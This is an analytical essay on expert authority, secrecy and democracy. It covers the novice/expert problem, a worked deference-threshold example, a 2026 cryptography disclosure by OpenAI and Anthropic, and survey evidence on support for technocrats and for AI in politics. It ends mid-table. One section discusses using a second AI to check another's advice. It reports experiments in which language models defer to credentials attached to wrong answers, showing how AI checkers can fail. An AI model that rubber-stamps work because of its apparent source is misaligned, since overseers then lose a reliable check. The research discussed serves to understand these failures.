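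Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, though governments could make their control much more democratic. This argument applies less well to AI. Companies sell AI to the public, so outsiders can test the released models, and few decisions about it have to be made within minutes. The nuclear case is still a useful warning against simply accepting a government's or company's claim that the technology itself requires secrecy, because the requirement may come from a strategy that the government or company could change.

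### How a layperson can judge an expert

Experts often disagree, so even a citizen who is happy to defer has to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. Socrates already raises it in a dialogue by Plato, where he wonders whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is more hopeful. He defines an expert as someone who, whatever their reputation, holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than most people do, and can use it to answer new questions.

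A scientist can judge a colleague by using their own knowledge of the subject, and a novice can't. But jurors who did not see a crime can still ask whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for evidence about experts that works in a similar way and finds five kinds:

- the arguments that rival experts give, and how well each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree;
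- what the bodies that assess experts, such as universities and licensing boards, think of them;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track record.

He considers an expert's track record perhaps the most useful evidence. A person who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the day an astronomer predicted. He is more cautious about counting how many experts agree, because ten experts who only repeat what an eleventh believes add no support to that belief.

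These clues are more useful for judging predictions of eclipses than for judging political advice, because a policy can take a decade to show its effects, and by then people disagree about what would have happened without it. Weighing the clues also takes some knowledge, such as which degrees are evidence of expertise. Secrecy removes most of the clues. If experts cannot publish their reasoning, a novice can't compare their arguments or ask other specialists about them, and has to rely on credentials and guesses about motives.

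### When the checker is another AI

An AI adviser makes all this harder because few people understand the limits of a chatbot that will answer anything. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts a chatbot with an AI-enabled washing machine, which people can reasonably trust if they understand well enough what it can and can't do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that AI systems should earn trust by showing that they are competent and by making their claims open to disproof. It also warns that human review of AI work could become obsolete. If an AI's reasoning is too long or too advanced for people to follow, the obvious alternative is to have another AI check it.

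In mathematics, people can rely on an AI's formal proof without trusting the AI, because a proof-checking program can verify every step. No such program exists for a forecast of how a housing bill will affect rents, so a second AI can only give another opinion on it.

The value of a second system's opinion depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. An independent checker might catch nine of those errors and miss one. A checker that learned from much the same data and shares the adviser's blind spots might miss five. In both cases the citizen sees two systems agreeing and cannot tell whether the checker has independently confirmed the advice or is repeating it, as Goldman's followers repeat their leader.

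Experiments have also found that language models defer to supposed experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement, along with earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models moved most towards the answers attributed to experts, even when those answers were wrong. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied how expert the endorser seemed and found that the models' accuracy shifted in proportion to that apparent expertise. When a highly qualified source endorsed a wrong answer, the models grew more confident in it. Models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to mislead as the others.

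These tests had clear right answers, so they provide little direct evidence about policy advice, but they suggest that an AI checker may defer to the credentials it should be examining. Whoever runs the check can partly address this by removing names and titles first. Bajaj and Tiganj's models also gave less weight to other language models than to human experts. This is mildly reassuring, because a checker that is told it is reading another AI's work may be less likely to approve it without proper scrutiny.

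### How much trust deference needs

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority must be both able and prepared to help the person who relies on it. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difference between being able to help and being prepared to.

A citizen faces a decision, and their own judgement would serve them with probability q = 0.6. An expert who shares their goals would serve them with probability p = 0.9. An expert with different goals would do so with probability only m = 0.3, because that expert steers towards something else. If s is the chance that the expert shares the citizen's goals, deferring succeeds with probability sp + (1 − s)m. This is better than the citizen's own judgement when

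s > (q − m)/(p − m) = (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

So the citizen should defer if the expert is more likely than not to share their goals. With different numbers, the citizen would need more or less trust in the expert before deferring.

| Case | q | p | m | Deferring pays if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Harder question | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
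| More skilled expert | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| More skilled expert whose bad faith costs more | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

Complexity favours experts because harder questions make the citizen's own judgement worse, so deferring becomes reasonable even towards someone they rather distrust. Greater skill also lowers the trust needed to defer, if nothing else changes. But a very capable adviser with the wrong goals may also be better at getting its own way, and if m falls below 0.21 in this example, deferring to the more skilled adviser requires more trust than deferring to the less skilled one did. This matters for AI because developers keep improving its skill while the public has little evidence about its goals.

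If an expert is no better a judge than the citizen, even complete trust gives the citizen no reason to defer. Dahl cited a 1980 review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong that found little benefit from expertise in prediction, so this would apply to many political forecasts. But if even a badly motivated expert would serve the citizen at least as well as their own judgement, the citizen may as well defer, whatever the expert's motives.

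The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad and covers a single decision, so it leaves out whether the citizen can stop deferring later. It also assumes the citizen has some idea of s, which secrecy makes very hard to estimate.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information such as bank details so that only the intended recipient can read it. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They advised moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand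 quantum computers.

The public had to take nearly all of this on trust: that the weaknesses were real, posed no immediate threat and were absent from the newer standards, and that withholding the details benefited everyone. Even someone with a doctorate in mathematics who read the statement closely could check little more of it than anyone else.

A few institutions knew more. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, had issued its own warning on 2 December. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and said that it concerned algorithms now in use. He gave no specifics. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) recounts press reports that the government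 had also briefed Apple, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, which asked it for more detail. Whitehouse's confirmation is valuable because his agency has the skill to judge the discovery and no obvious reason to promote two American companies, but it is a second opinion given without the reasoning behind it.

Earlier that week, outsiders had been able to check Anthropic's research. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that rumours had spread over the Thanksgiving weekend that AI had broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects online banking, and that Anthropic's share price rose 15 per cent amid the rumours. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a different subject, lattice cryptography, which underlies two of the main post-quantum standards. It had shared drafts with outside cryptographers, and a group of more than 20 of them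 published an assessment the same day. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, explained in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer. No realistic computer could come close to performing even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish what a result means for security. People also have to assess that, and publication let specialists with different employers do so publicly. The weaknesses that the companies announced on 5 December have had no comparable public review.

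There were good reasons to treat the weaknesses differently. The lattice attack was harmless in practice, so publishing it helped researchers and gave attackers little they could use. The other weaknesses affect systems in use, and no single company can repair them, because banks, browser makers and governments each have to replace their own software. Whitehouse said that 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, which leaves 30 per cent that a published method might expose. Even naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, though it would also show defenders what to replace first. Some hints are already public. Zvi Mowshowitz records in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used standard.

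Van Buuren's discussion of nuclear secrets suggests that secrecy can be acceptable in a democracy if the public can discuss what kind of thing officials are hiding and why, and if the information eventually comes out. The two companies did reasonably well on the first condition, since they said that weaknesses existed, what they were withholding and what people should do, but they gave no date for publication. Their secret will matter less as systems change over, unlike a nuclear bluff, which loses its value whenever someone reveals it. The companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, and the NCSC wants British organisations to complete the most urgent work by the start of 2031. The companies could easily have promised to review the secrecy at one of those points.

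Secrecy also helps only if the companies can keep their methods secret. *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (Newsit, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies' security was at or slightly below the third of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND. That level is enough to stop ordinary attackers but not espionage by foreign states. The companies say they have since tightened security around their most capable models. If a foreign intelligence service obtained the methods anyway, secrecy would mainly keep the people at risk from learning about them.

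The threshold calculation gives different answers for different parts of the statement. The advice to move to post-quantum cryptography is good even if the companies' motives are poor, because governments and independent cryptographers were already recommending it. In the example's terms, m is at least as high as q, so a citizen can follow the advice without deciding whether to trust the companies.

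Accepting the companies' argument against slowing their research requires more trust. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Sabah describes a milder option of confining the work to small teams. The NSA did not immediately comment, and the companies appear to be continuing. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

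Goldwasser may well be right. But the companies benefit from carrying on, and the NSA, which spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, has reasons to want fewer people to know about such weaknesses. This is a severe form of Goldman's problem, because two experts seem to disagree, both have something to gain, and the novice can't examine the evidence behind either position. Congress's intelligence committees could question both sides in private, and voters can at least remove their members.

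## Who wants experts to govern, and what crises do to that wish

Citizens can have good reasons to defer to experts and still not want to. But in many countries a majority tells pollsters that experts should make the important decisions, although the size of that majority depends a great deal on how the pollsters ask. These surveys mostly contradict Michael Gove, Britain's Justice Secretary, who claimed before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union that people in the country had "had enough of experts".

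### How many people want expert rule

Every few years, the World Values Survey asks people around the world how good or bad it would be if experts made decisions in place of the government. Vittori and Paulis (2024), in *Experts replacing governments?*, pooled the answers of about 145,000 people in 58 countries between 1995 and 2020, and found that 60.6 per cent called the idea fairly good or very good. Support was highest in the latest round, at 64.3 per cent, but it had been fairly stable before then, so this is weak evidence of a long-term rise. People in the best-functioning democracies were less keen on the idea than people elsewhere.

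This question is easy to say yes to because it leaves out who would choose the experts, which subjects they would control and whether anyone could dismiss them. It also means different things in different places. Someone who lives under a dictator and prefers experts to "the government" may just want less arbitrary rule.

Bertsou and Caramani, in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, used a stricter test in nine European countries. They asked whether ordinary people know which policies are good for them, whether science should guide policy more than ideology does, and whether parties do more harm than good. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers. About 12 per cent of respondents had a consistently technocratic outlook: they valued expertise, disliked party politics and doubted the public's judgement. In Southern and Eastern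 Europe the share was between 13 and 20 per cent.

The gap between 12 and 60 per cent mostly reflects the difference between having a worked-out belief in government by experts and simply liking the idea. Bertsou and Caramani found that people with populist attitudes, who distrust elites and want ordinary people to have more power, also wanted more expertise in politics. These people would presumably agree that experts should decide, but object if the experts overruled them.

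Many people also see no conflict between expert rule and democracy. In *Government Performance and Democracy*, Becher, Longuet-Marx and colleagues surveyed 22,500 people in 12 countries in July 2020, about 9,000 of them in France. Fifty-nine per cent said rule by experts was a good way to govern, and 90 per cent said democracy was, so at least 49 per cent approved of both. Perhaps they imagined an elected government that lets specialists do their work, which is very different from rule by Dahl's guardians.

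### Distrust, powerlessness and authoritarian values

Chiru and Enyedi (2021), in *Who wants technocrats?*, studied which traits go with support for expert rule. They used a 2017 online survey of 10,719 people in seven European countries, Argentina and Brazil, and measured support on a scale from 0 to 1 by combining answers to two questions. One asked whether the country would be better governed if politicians made way for non-political ministers, and the other asked whether experts should take political decisions.

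Two traits predicted support in all nine countries. People who felt they had no say and politicians didn't care what they thought scored about 0.15 higher than people who felt the opposite. People with the most authoritarian values, who wanted obedient children and much harsher sentences for criminals, scored about 0.20 higher than those with the least. Someone with both traits scored almost 0.4 higher than someone with neither. Concern about corruption had a smaller effect.

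These two traits probably lead people to favor government by experts for different reasons. Someone who thinks politicians never listen would not expect to lose any influence if power moved from politicians to experts. Someone with authoritarian values may simply dislike the arguing and bargaining of party politics, and experts seem to offer one correct answer without it.

Vittori and Paulis found similar patterns in their much larger sample. Support for expert rule was higher among people with little interest in politics and, to a smaller extent, among those who distrusted parliament, parties and the government. Authoritarian attitudes had about three times the effect of low interest, but Vittori and Paulis had to measure them with a single question. In the earlier survey rounds, it was about whether democracies are bad at keeping order, and in the later ones, about the army taking over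 from an incompetent government. Anyone who would let the army replace politicians might well let experts do it, so the two answers may partly express the same attitude. Chiru and Enyedi's result is more convincing because their questions about children and criminals don't mention government.

Support for experts also comes from people who are not alienated. Chiru and Enyedi found more of it among people with university degrees, comfortable incomes and memberships of clubs and associations. In Britain, Switzerland and Brazil, people satisfied with democracy supported experts more than dissatisfied people did. Bertsou and Caramani's technocratic citizens were also better educated, more interested in politics and more trusting of it than the populists. Vittori and Paulis found that North Americans who trusted political institutions more also supported experts more, the reverse of the European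 pattern.

At least two groups seem to want experts to govern. One has given up on politicians and would try almost anything else. The other is doing rather well and may like experts because experts are like them. To win back the first group, a government would have to show that it listens, while the second might be content with better-qualified ministers.

A country's experience of technocratic government may also matter. Support was about 8 per cent higher in countries that had lived under fully technocratic cabinets, such as Greece and Romania, than in countries that had never had a technocratic government. Chiru and Enyedi call technocracy a "slippery slope" because people seem to get used to it. They may be right, but nine countries are too few to establish this, and the cause could run the other way, since parties have more reason to appoint experts where voters already like them. Support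 in the Netherlands was among the highest of the nine, although the country had never had a fully technocratic cabinet.

### Which experts, and for which part of the job

The word "experts" already implies competence. Panel, Paulis and colleagues (2023) left it out of most of the candidate descriptions in *The Lure of Technocrats*. In July 2021 they showed about 9,700 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom pairs of imaginary ministers and asked which one they preferred. In this conjoint experiment, the candidates' features varied at random so that the researchers could separate the effect of each feature. A candidate for agriculture minister might be a professor of agronomy, the head of a food company or the chair of a parliamentary committee. Some candidates belonged to a party and others did not. Some would follow the majority in parliament, some public opinion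 and some their own expertise.

Experience in the ministry's field raised a candidate's chance of winning by only about 4 percentage points. Agreeing with the respondent about policy mattered more. In an earlier experiment in Spain, expertise raised the chance by 30 points, but that experiment compared "a renowned expert in economics" with someone who had no experience of the subject. Panel and colleagues suspect that this wording explains part of the difference.

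Preferences also differed among the six countries. Italians, Poles and Spaniards preferred ministers without a party and disliked those who would follow parliament. In Italy and Poland, support for a prime minister was more than 15 points lower if they promised to follow the parliamentary majority than if they relied on their own expertise. In Germany and Britain, party membership made almost no difference. The Germans, British and French preferred a minister who would do what citizens wanted over one who would trust their own knowledge.

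The most popular candidate overall was a younger woman from a working-class family, an academic who knew the field, belonged to no party and would follow public opinion. Respondents would choose her about two times in three. She has a guardian's knowledge, but she would use it to carry out the public's wishes rather than to decide what the public ought to want.

Voters also see some use in politicians. Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik (2024), in *Why do people like technocrats?*, described new ministers to 3,072 Austrians and varied whether they had relevant experience and whether they belonged to the People's Party, then the senior party in government. Respondents thought party members were less competent on the issues than non-members with the same experience, unless they supported the party themselves. But they expected party members to be better at negotiating. Many respondents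 seem to have understood that ministers also need to get their plans through parliament.

Panel and colleagues set out to extend a 2017 conjoint experiment in which 7,357 people in seven European democracies each chose between two ways of handling an issue such as climate change or immigration. Each option named who would design the policy, decide on it and carry it out. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose an option when independent experts replaced elected politicians at one of these stages.

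| Stage | Elected alternative | All five issues | Climate change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | National government | +9 | +18 |
| Deciding on it | Vote in parliament | No clear difference | +7.5 |
| Carrying it out | Committee of all parties in parliament | +9 | +18 |

People wanted experts to prepare and implement policies, but on average they had no preference between experts and parliament for making the decision. The experiment's designer had predicted that they would prefer parliament. A referendum was about 5 points more popular than a parliamentary vote. Some people may hold strong views on either side that cancel out in the averages, and the extra support for experts came from respondents with low or medium trust in politics.

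People who would hand over only the design of policy, leaving the final vote to elected politicians, may be giving away more than they intend, because designing a policy includes choosing which options are put to a vote. The members of the imaginary legislature also kept the final vote, but the system's rankings came to determine the outcome.

### What the pandemic changed in Spain

All of this describes fairly normal times. The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers see what happens when a danger arrives suddenly and most people depend on specialists to understand it.

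The best evidence comes from a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly and so can show whether individuals changed their minds. *Pandemics meet democracy* (Amat, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight online surveys run in Spain between January 2020 and January 2024. The first took place just before the outbreak reached Europe, and the second in March 2020, shortly after the government ordered people to stay at home. Each survey had between 773 and 2,198 respondents, some of them new (Amat, Arenas and colleagues, *Supporting information for "Pandemics meet democracy"*).

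Three questions measured technocratic attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7. They asked whether people would rather vote for a party that had governed well than one that shared their ideas, whether politicians should set aside their programmes and treat problems as technical ones, and whether experts rather than politicians should choose policies. Between January and March 2020, the average answer rose by a modest quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), or about 0.3 of a point. In January 2024, months after the health emergency ended, support was still clearly higher than before the pandemic.

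Spaniards also changed their minds about what matters most in a politician. The share who ranked competence first rose by about 7 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, while the share who ranked honesty first fell by about 10 points. These shifts also lasted until 2024. Hardly anyone ranked shared ideology first at any time.

Other attitudes rose sharply and then faded. Starting in March 2020, Amat and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to read about the coronavirus, climate change or international terrorism. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that the threat justified drastic measures even if these limited individual freedom, and that the country needed to unite around a strong leader.

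In March 2020, people who read about the coronavirus were much more willing to accept limits on freedom than those who read about climate change or terrorism, by more than two points. Willingness was also unusually high in the other two groups, perhaps because fear of the virus affected how people saw those threats. After the first lockdown, it fell quickly in those two groups and more slowly in the coronavirus group. The coronavirus group remained the most willing until late 2021, but by January 2024 it was the least willing. Support for a strong leader followed a similar pattern, with smaller differences between groups.

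Amat and colleagues think that Spaniards came to value expertise more but did not become less democratic. In their view, what people learned about expertise stayed with them, but they accepted limits on freedom only for as long as the danger seemed to require them. They add that parties may have helped to sustain the greater regard for expertise by presenting themselves as competent managers.

If this is right, the public would find it easier to take back emergency powers than power given to experts, because people stop wanting emergency powers when the emergency ends. A greater readiness to let experts decide could outlast the events that caused it, and few people would notice that they had changed.

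The finding about experts calls for some caution because the experiment with the three threats covered only freedom and leadership. The finding rests instead on comparing Spain before and after the pandemic, without a similar country that escaped it. Only one survey came before the pandemic, so we can't tell whether attitudes were already changing. That survey also took place in the month when Spain finally formed a government after two general elections in a year. Inflation and the war in Ukraine came between 2020 and 2024, so something other than COVID may have kept support for experts high.

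Support for experts rose most among people who had started with the least. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one next time. But that can't explain why the average for the whole sample rose. At first, support rose more among women, young people, the better educated and those who expected the virus to make them seriously ill.

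### The pandemic elsewhere

Support for experts also seems to have risen in other countries, at least for a while. In December 2020, Eri Bertsou surveyed more than 10,000 people in nine European countries and the United States, using the approach from her work with Caramani. The University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025) reports that 15.2 per cent had a technocratic outlook, and that the European shares were moderately higher than in 2017. Poland had the highest share, at 21.5 per cent, and the United States the lowest of those reported, at 11.5 per cent. The respondents were different from those in 2017, and the pandemic was only about a year old, so the survey can't show whether anyone permanently changed their mind.

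*Existential insecurity and deference to authority* suggests that fear is part of the explanation. It compares surveys from eight countries before and after March 2020 and also uses weekly polls from the United Kingdom. Support for both political and technocratic authority rose well above its long-term level. When the risk from the virus was high, people who reported fear and stress approved more of their institutions.

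Some people may want experts to make decisions only during a crisis. When YouGov asked whether handing decisions to experts was a good approach in a crisis, 86 per cent of Spaniards, 68 per cent of Britons and 60 per cent of Americans said yes. In Germany, 48 per cent said yes and 35 per cent thought it a bad approach.

The United States is the main exception to the rise. The Week's *Americans don't trust experts or populists. What's left?* describes a report in which American support for expert authority fell significantly after 2020, while more than 60 per cent of Western Europeans wanted experts to make important decisions. American support for strong leaders had fallen too. A crisis may raise support for experts only where people do not come to see them as partisan. There is a hint of this in the St. Gallen summary, where technocratic citizens judged their governments more harshly in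 Britain and the United States, whose leaders had departed from scientific advice.

In *The Great Reset*, Foa, Romero-Vidal and Klassen used data from 81,857 people in 27 countries and found that the pandemic had reversed the rise of populism. This reversal is consistent with a move towards experts but does not prove one, because populists often wanted expertise already.

Becher and colleagues asked whether a government that handles a crisis badly turns people against democracy. In their July 2020 survey, each person read one message about health and one about the economy. Each message gave good or bad news, and some also praised or blamed the government. The messages were randomly assigned, so the researchers could use them to estimate the effects of lower satisfaction with the head of government. A one-point fall reduced satisfaction with the way democracy was working by about half a point,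 but had no reliable effect on support for rule by a strong leader, the army or experts, or for democracy as a system.

This is good news for democracy, since people blamed the way it was working without giving up on it. The result is much less informative about experts, because the estimated effect on support for expert rule was close to zero but so uncertain that a large effect in either direction would also fit the data. It also doesn't contradict the Spanish findings. Becher and colleagues compared people who had read different messages during the pandemic, while Amat and colleagues compared the same people before and after it began. A pandemic could make everyone keener on experts even if disappointment with a particular leader does not.

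In *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues tested how people respond when they learn that emergency measures might last. They surveyed 8,196 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States in the spring of 2020. Half read about strict measures that had apparently contained the virus in China and South Korea, and about warnings from groups such as Human Rights Watch that civil liberties might not recover afterwards.

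Those who read this became more worried that governments would misuse the data they collected, and their willingness to give up their own rights fell slightly, by 0.14 from an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Respondents also said how many lives a policy would have to save, out of 100 people who would otherwise die, before they would accept it. People without the information wanted at least 51 before letting the government track infected people's phones, and those with it wanted about 55. Support for democracy and for delegating decisions to experts did not change.

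The effects are small, and because the researchers presented the Asian measures and the warnings together, their effects can't be separated. The results are still useful evidence that people care whether a sacrifice will end. That concern applied to privacy and freedom of movement but apparently not to expert authority, perhaps because letting experts decide doesn't feel like a sacrifice. Alsan and colleagues also found that people in badly affected areas had been more willing to set aside democratic procedures that spring, but that this willingness faded with time.

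### Whether a technological shock works like a pandemic

There is little direct evidence that rapid technological change makes people want experts in charge. It consists mainly of a movement from the 1930s, which arose before modern opinion polls, and a British experiment that did not measure support for expert rule. The other evidence concerns responses to a disease and applies to technological change only by analogy.

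The American technocracy movement is the closest historical example. In the winter of 1932–33, with about a quarter of the workforce unemployed, a group around Howard Scott at Columbia University became famous for arguing that machines were destroying jobs faster than the economy could replace them. The group said that engineers should run the economy, because politicians and businessmen did not understand the machines, and that certificates for units of energy should replace money. Newspapers covered the group heavily for a few weeks. Then Scott gave a poor speech on national radio in January 1933, reporters questioned his engineering credentials, and the Columbia group broke up. His organisation, Technocracy Inc., kept some devoted members for decades but never came close to power.

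This shows that a frightening technology can quickly draw people to the idea of expert rule, and that their interest can fade just as fast. It doesn't show how many people wanted expert rule, because George Gallup didn't found his polling institute until 1935. It's also hard to tell how much of the interest came from fear of machines and how much from the misery of the Depression. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933 and filled new federal agencies with specialists, which may have met some of the demand. Those specialists worked for an elected president, so the public got more expert government without accepting Scott's guardians.

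The movement's collapse doesn't contradict the lasting change in Spain, because a movement can disappear while the feeling behind it survives. Without polls, nobody knows whether Americans trusted engineers more in 1935 than in 1930.

The British experiment tested a much milder shock. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023, when most people in Britain had never used such a tool. Each participant had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two texts was more persuasive and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Then they asked everyone about jobs, AI and social policy.

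People who had used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs than people who hadn't. They were more likely to think AI is beneficial and less likely to want the government to limit it. But they were also more supportive of the government providing training for anyone who wanted it, an effect that came entirely from men. They placed themselves further to the left, and there was weaker evidence that they wanted more help for the unemployed. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users expected to do well themselves but worried about others.

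Contact with AI made people want the state to do more to protect workers, but made them less interested in having it restrain the technology. Neither is a wish to hand power to experts. Half an hour with a chatbot in 2023, which came as a pleasant surprise, is also a poor guide to how people would react to years of rapid change or to a crisis such as a lockdown.

Other research on automation gives little reason to expect deference. Haslberger and colleagues describe an experiment in Spain in which information about the risks of new technology made people want to slow it down. They also cite several studies from Europe and the United States in which the people hurt most by technological change were more likely to vote for the populist right or other parties opposed to the status quo. American voters also rejected data centres in November 2026. In these cases people seem to want control over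 the technology and to seek it through politics.

Differences between a pandemic and the spread of AI might explain this. COVID threatened nearly everyone at once, and people could follow its progress in daily death counts. AI helps some people while it threatens others, and its effects on jobs are hard to see until long afterwards. Most people in the pandemic also wanted fewer deaths, even when they disagreed about what to sacrifice to prevent them. There is no such agreement about what AI should do, so experts can settle fewer of the questions it raises.

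A sudden disaster would be more like March 2020. If an AI system shut down hospitals or banks across a country, people would be frightened and would need specialists to tell them what had happened. The Spanish results suggest that they might accept drastic measures for a year or two and favour experts for longer, but this is a guess from one country and one disease. A better and fairly cheap test would be to ask the same people about expert rule every year as AI spreads, and to add AI to the list of threats in the Spanish experiment.

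Even then, it would matter who the experts were. Many of the scientists who advised governments about COVID worked for universities or public agencies, whereas many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. In the experiment by Panel and colleagues, professors gained support in Italy, Poland and Spain, gained a little in Germany, and lost none in France or Britain. Business leaders did well in the first three countries, but in the other three a business career counted against candidates for at least some posts. People who were glad to leave a pandemic to epidemiologists may be less willing to leave AI to the staff of AI companies.

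## Whether people want AI to make political decisions

People who distrust both politicians and AI companies might still trust the AI itself. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. In its latest survey, the Project found that almost 37 per cent think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. These figures are often quoted, but researchers who ask people directly whether they want AI to govern find very little support for it.

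### Where the 58 and 37 per cent come from

The Global Dialogues are online sessions in which about 1,000 people from around 70 countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's opinions. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, the organisers recruit participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions.

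The Collective Intelligence Project has described these participants in different ways. In the 2025 index, it called them a representative sample of the globe. When a reader asked about methods, it called one round's participants a "stratified representative sample", which normally means that organisers matched them to the population on a few characteristics. It is more careful about Round 9, the latest, which it says is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". Two-thirds of the 1,103 participants were under 35, and the group was unusually urban and familiar with digital technology.

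Matching can't fix this completely, because a 60-year-old farmer who answers online surveys for money probably differs from one who doesn't. In a British YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 34 per cent of people who used AI every day had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 76 per cent of non-users. An online panel is likely to have too many daily users and too few non-users, so the Global Dialogues probably make the world look friendlier to AI than it is.

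The 58 per cent also seems to mean something different from its description in the index. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 per cent of the 1,052 participants in the fourth round said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent said the same of elected officials. These look like answers to two separate questions, in which case nobody had to say which they trusted more.

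The difference matters because some people may have trusted both. From the two ratings alone, we can tell only that the share who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials was between 30 per cent (58 − 28), if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, and 58 per cent, if nobody trusted both. It is safer to say that about twice as many participants trusted chatbots as trusted elected officials.

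A chatbot can also act in someone's best interests much more easily than a political representative can. It can give a user good advice about a rash without making anyone else worse off, whereas a representative has thousands of constituents who want incompatible things and is bound to disappoint some of them. A chatbot that had to write the national budget would disappoint people too, and the share who trust it would probably fall below 58 per cent.

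In the survey, 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, so more than 60 per cent did not agree. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes this large minority as if it were the whole public, stating that "the global public consistently reported" that AI could decide better. The article also noted small increases in agreement from round to round between March and August 2025. But agreement was about 38 per cent in the fourth round and 36.6 per cent in the ninth, and even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so there is no clear trend.

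The statement also uses the word "could", so agreeing with it does not mean wanting AI to take over. Someone may agree because they think highly of AI or because they think very little of their representatives.

### Helping politicians or replacing them

Respondents in the ninth round also chose how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Even if all of the 3.7 per cent believed that AI could do better than their representatives, they would be only about a tenth of the people who believe this.

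This comparison is a little unfair, because community decisions are mostly local and the other question was about elected representatives in general. Respondents could also choose to decide for themselves, which is attractive but impractical for most national legislation. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them, so on this evidence people might reject parliaments almost as firmly as they reject AI.

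The organisers also asked participants in this round to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 per cent said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said that it should never set a criminal sentence. In the earlier calculation about when to defer to an expert, greater skill usually made deferring easier to justify, but assuming greater skill did not persuade most participants to defer to AI on these decisions. They seem to care about who decides as well as how good the decision is. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed that people should make such decisions because they, unlike AI, have to live with the results.

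The same participants were quite happy to have AI's help. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8 per cent preferred assistance from AI and 28 per cent preferred it from a human. About a quarter would let AI represent their arguments, but fewer than one in ten would send it to a meeting in their place. Nearly half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing. The nine-country survey of support for technocrats found that people who feel this way are more likely to want human experts in charge. Yet 77 per cent of participants in the Global Dialogue said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. They might not follow through, but their answers suggest that they haven't given up on deciding.

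Surveys with better samples also find a gap between support for AI that helps politicians and support for AI that decides for them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) uses survey answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

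| | AI helps members of parliament | AI or robots decide for politicians |
|---|---|---|
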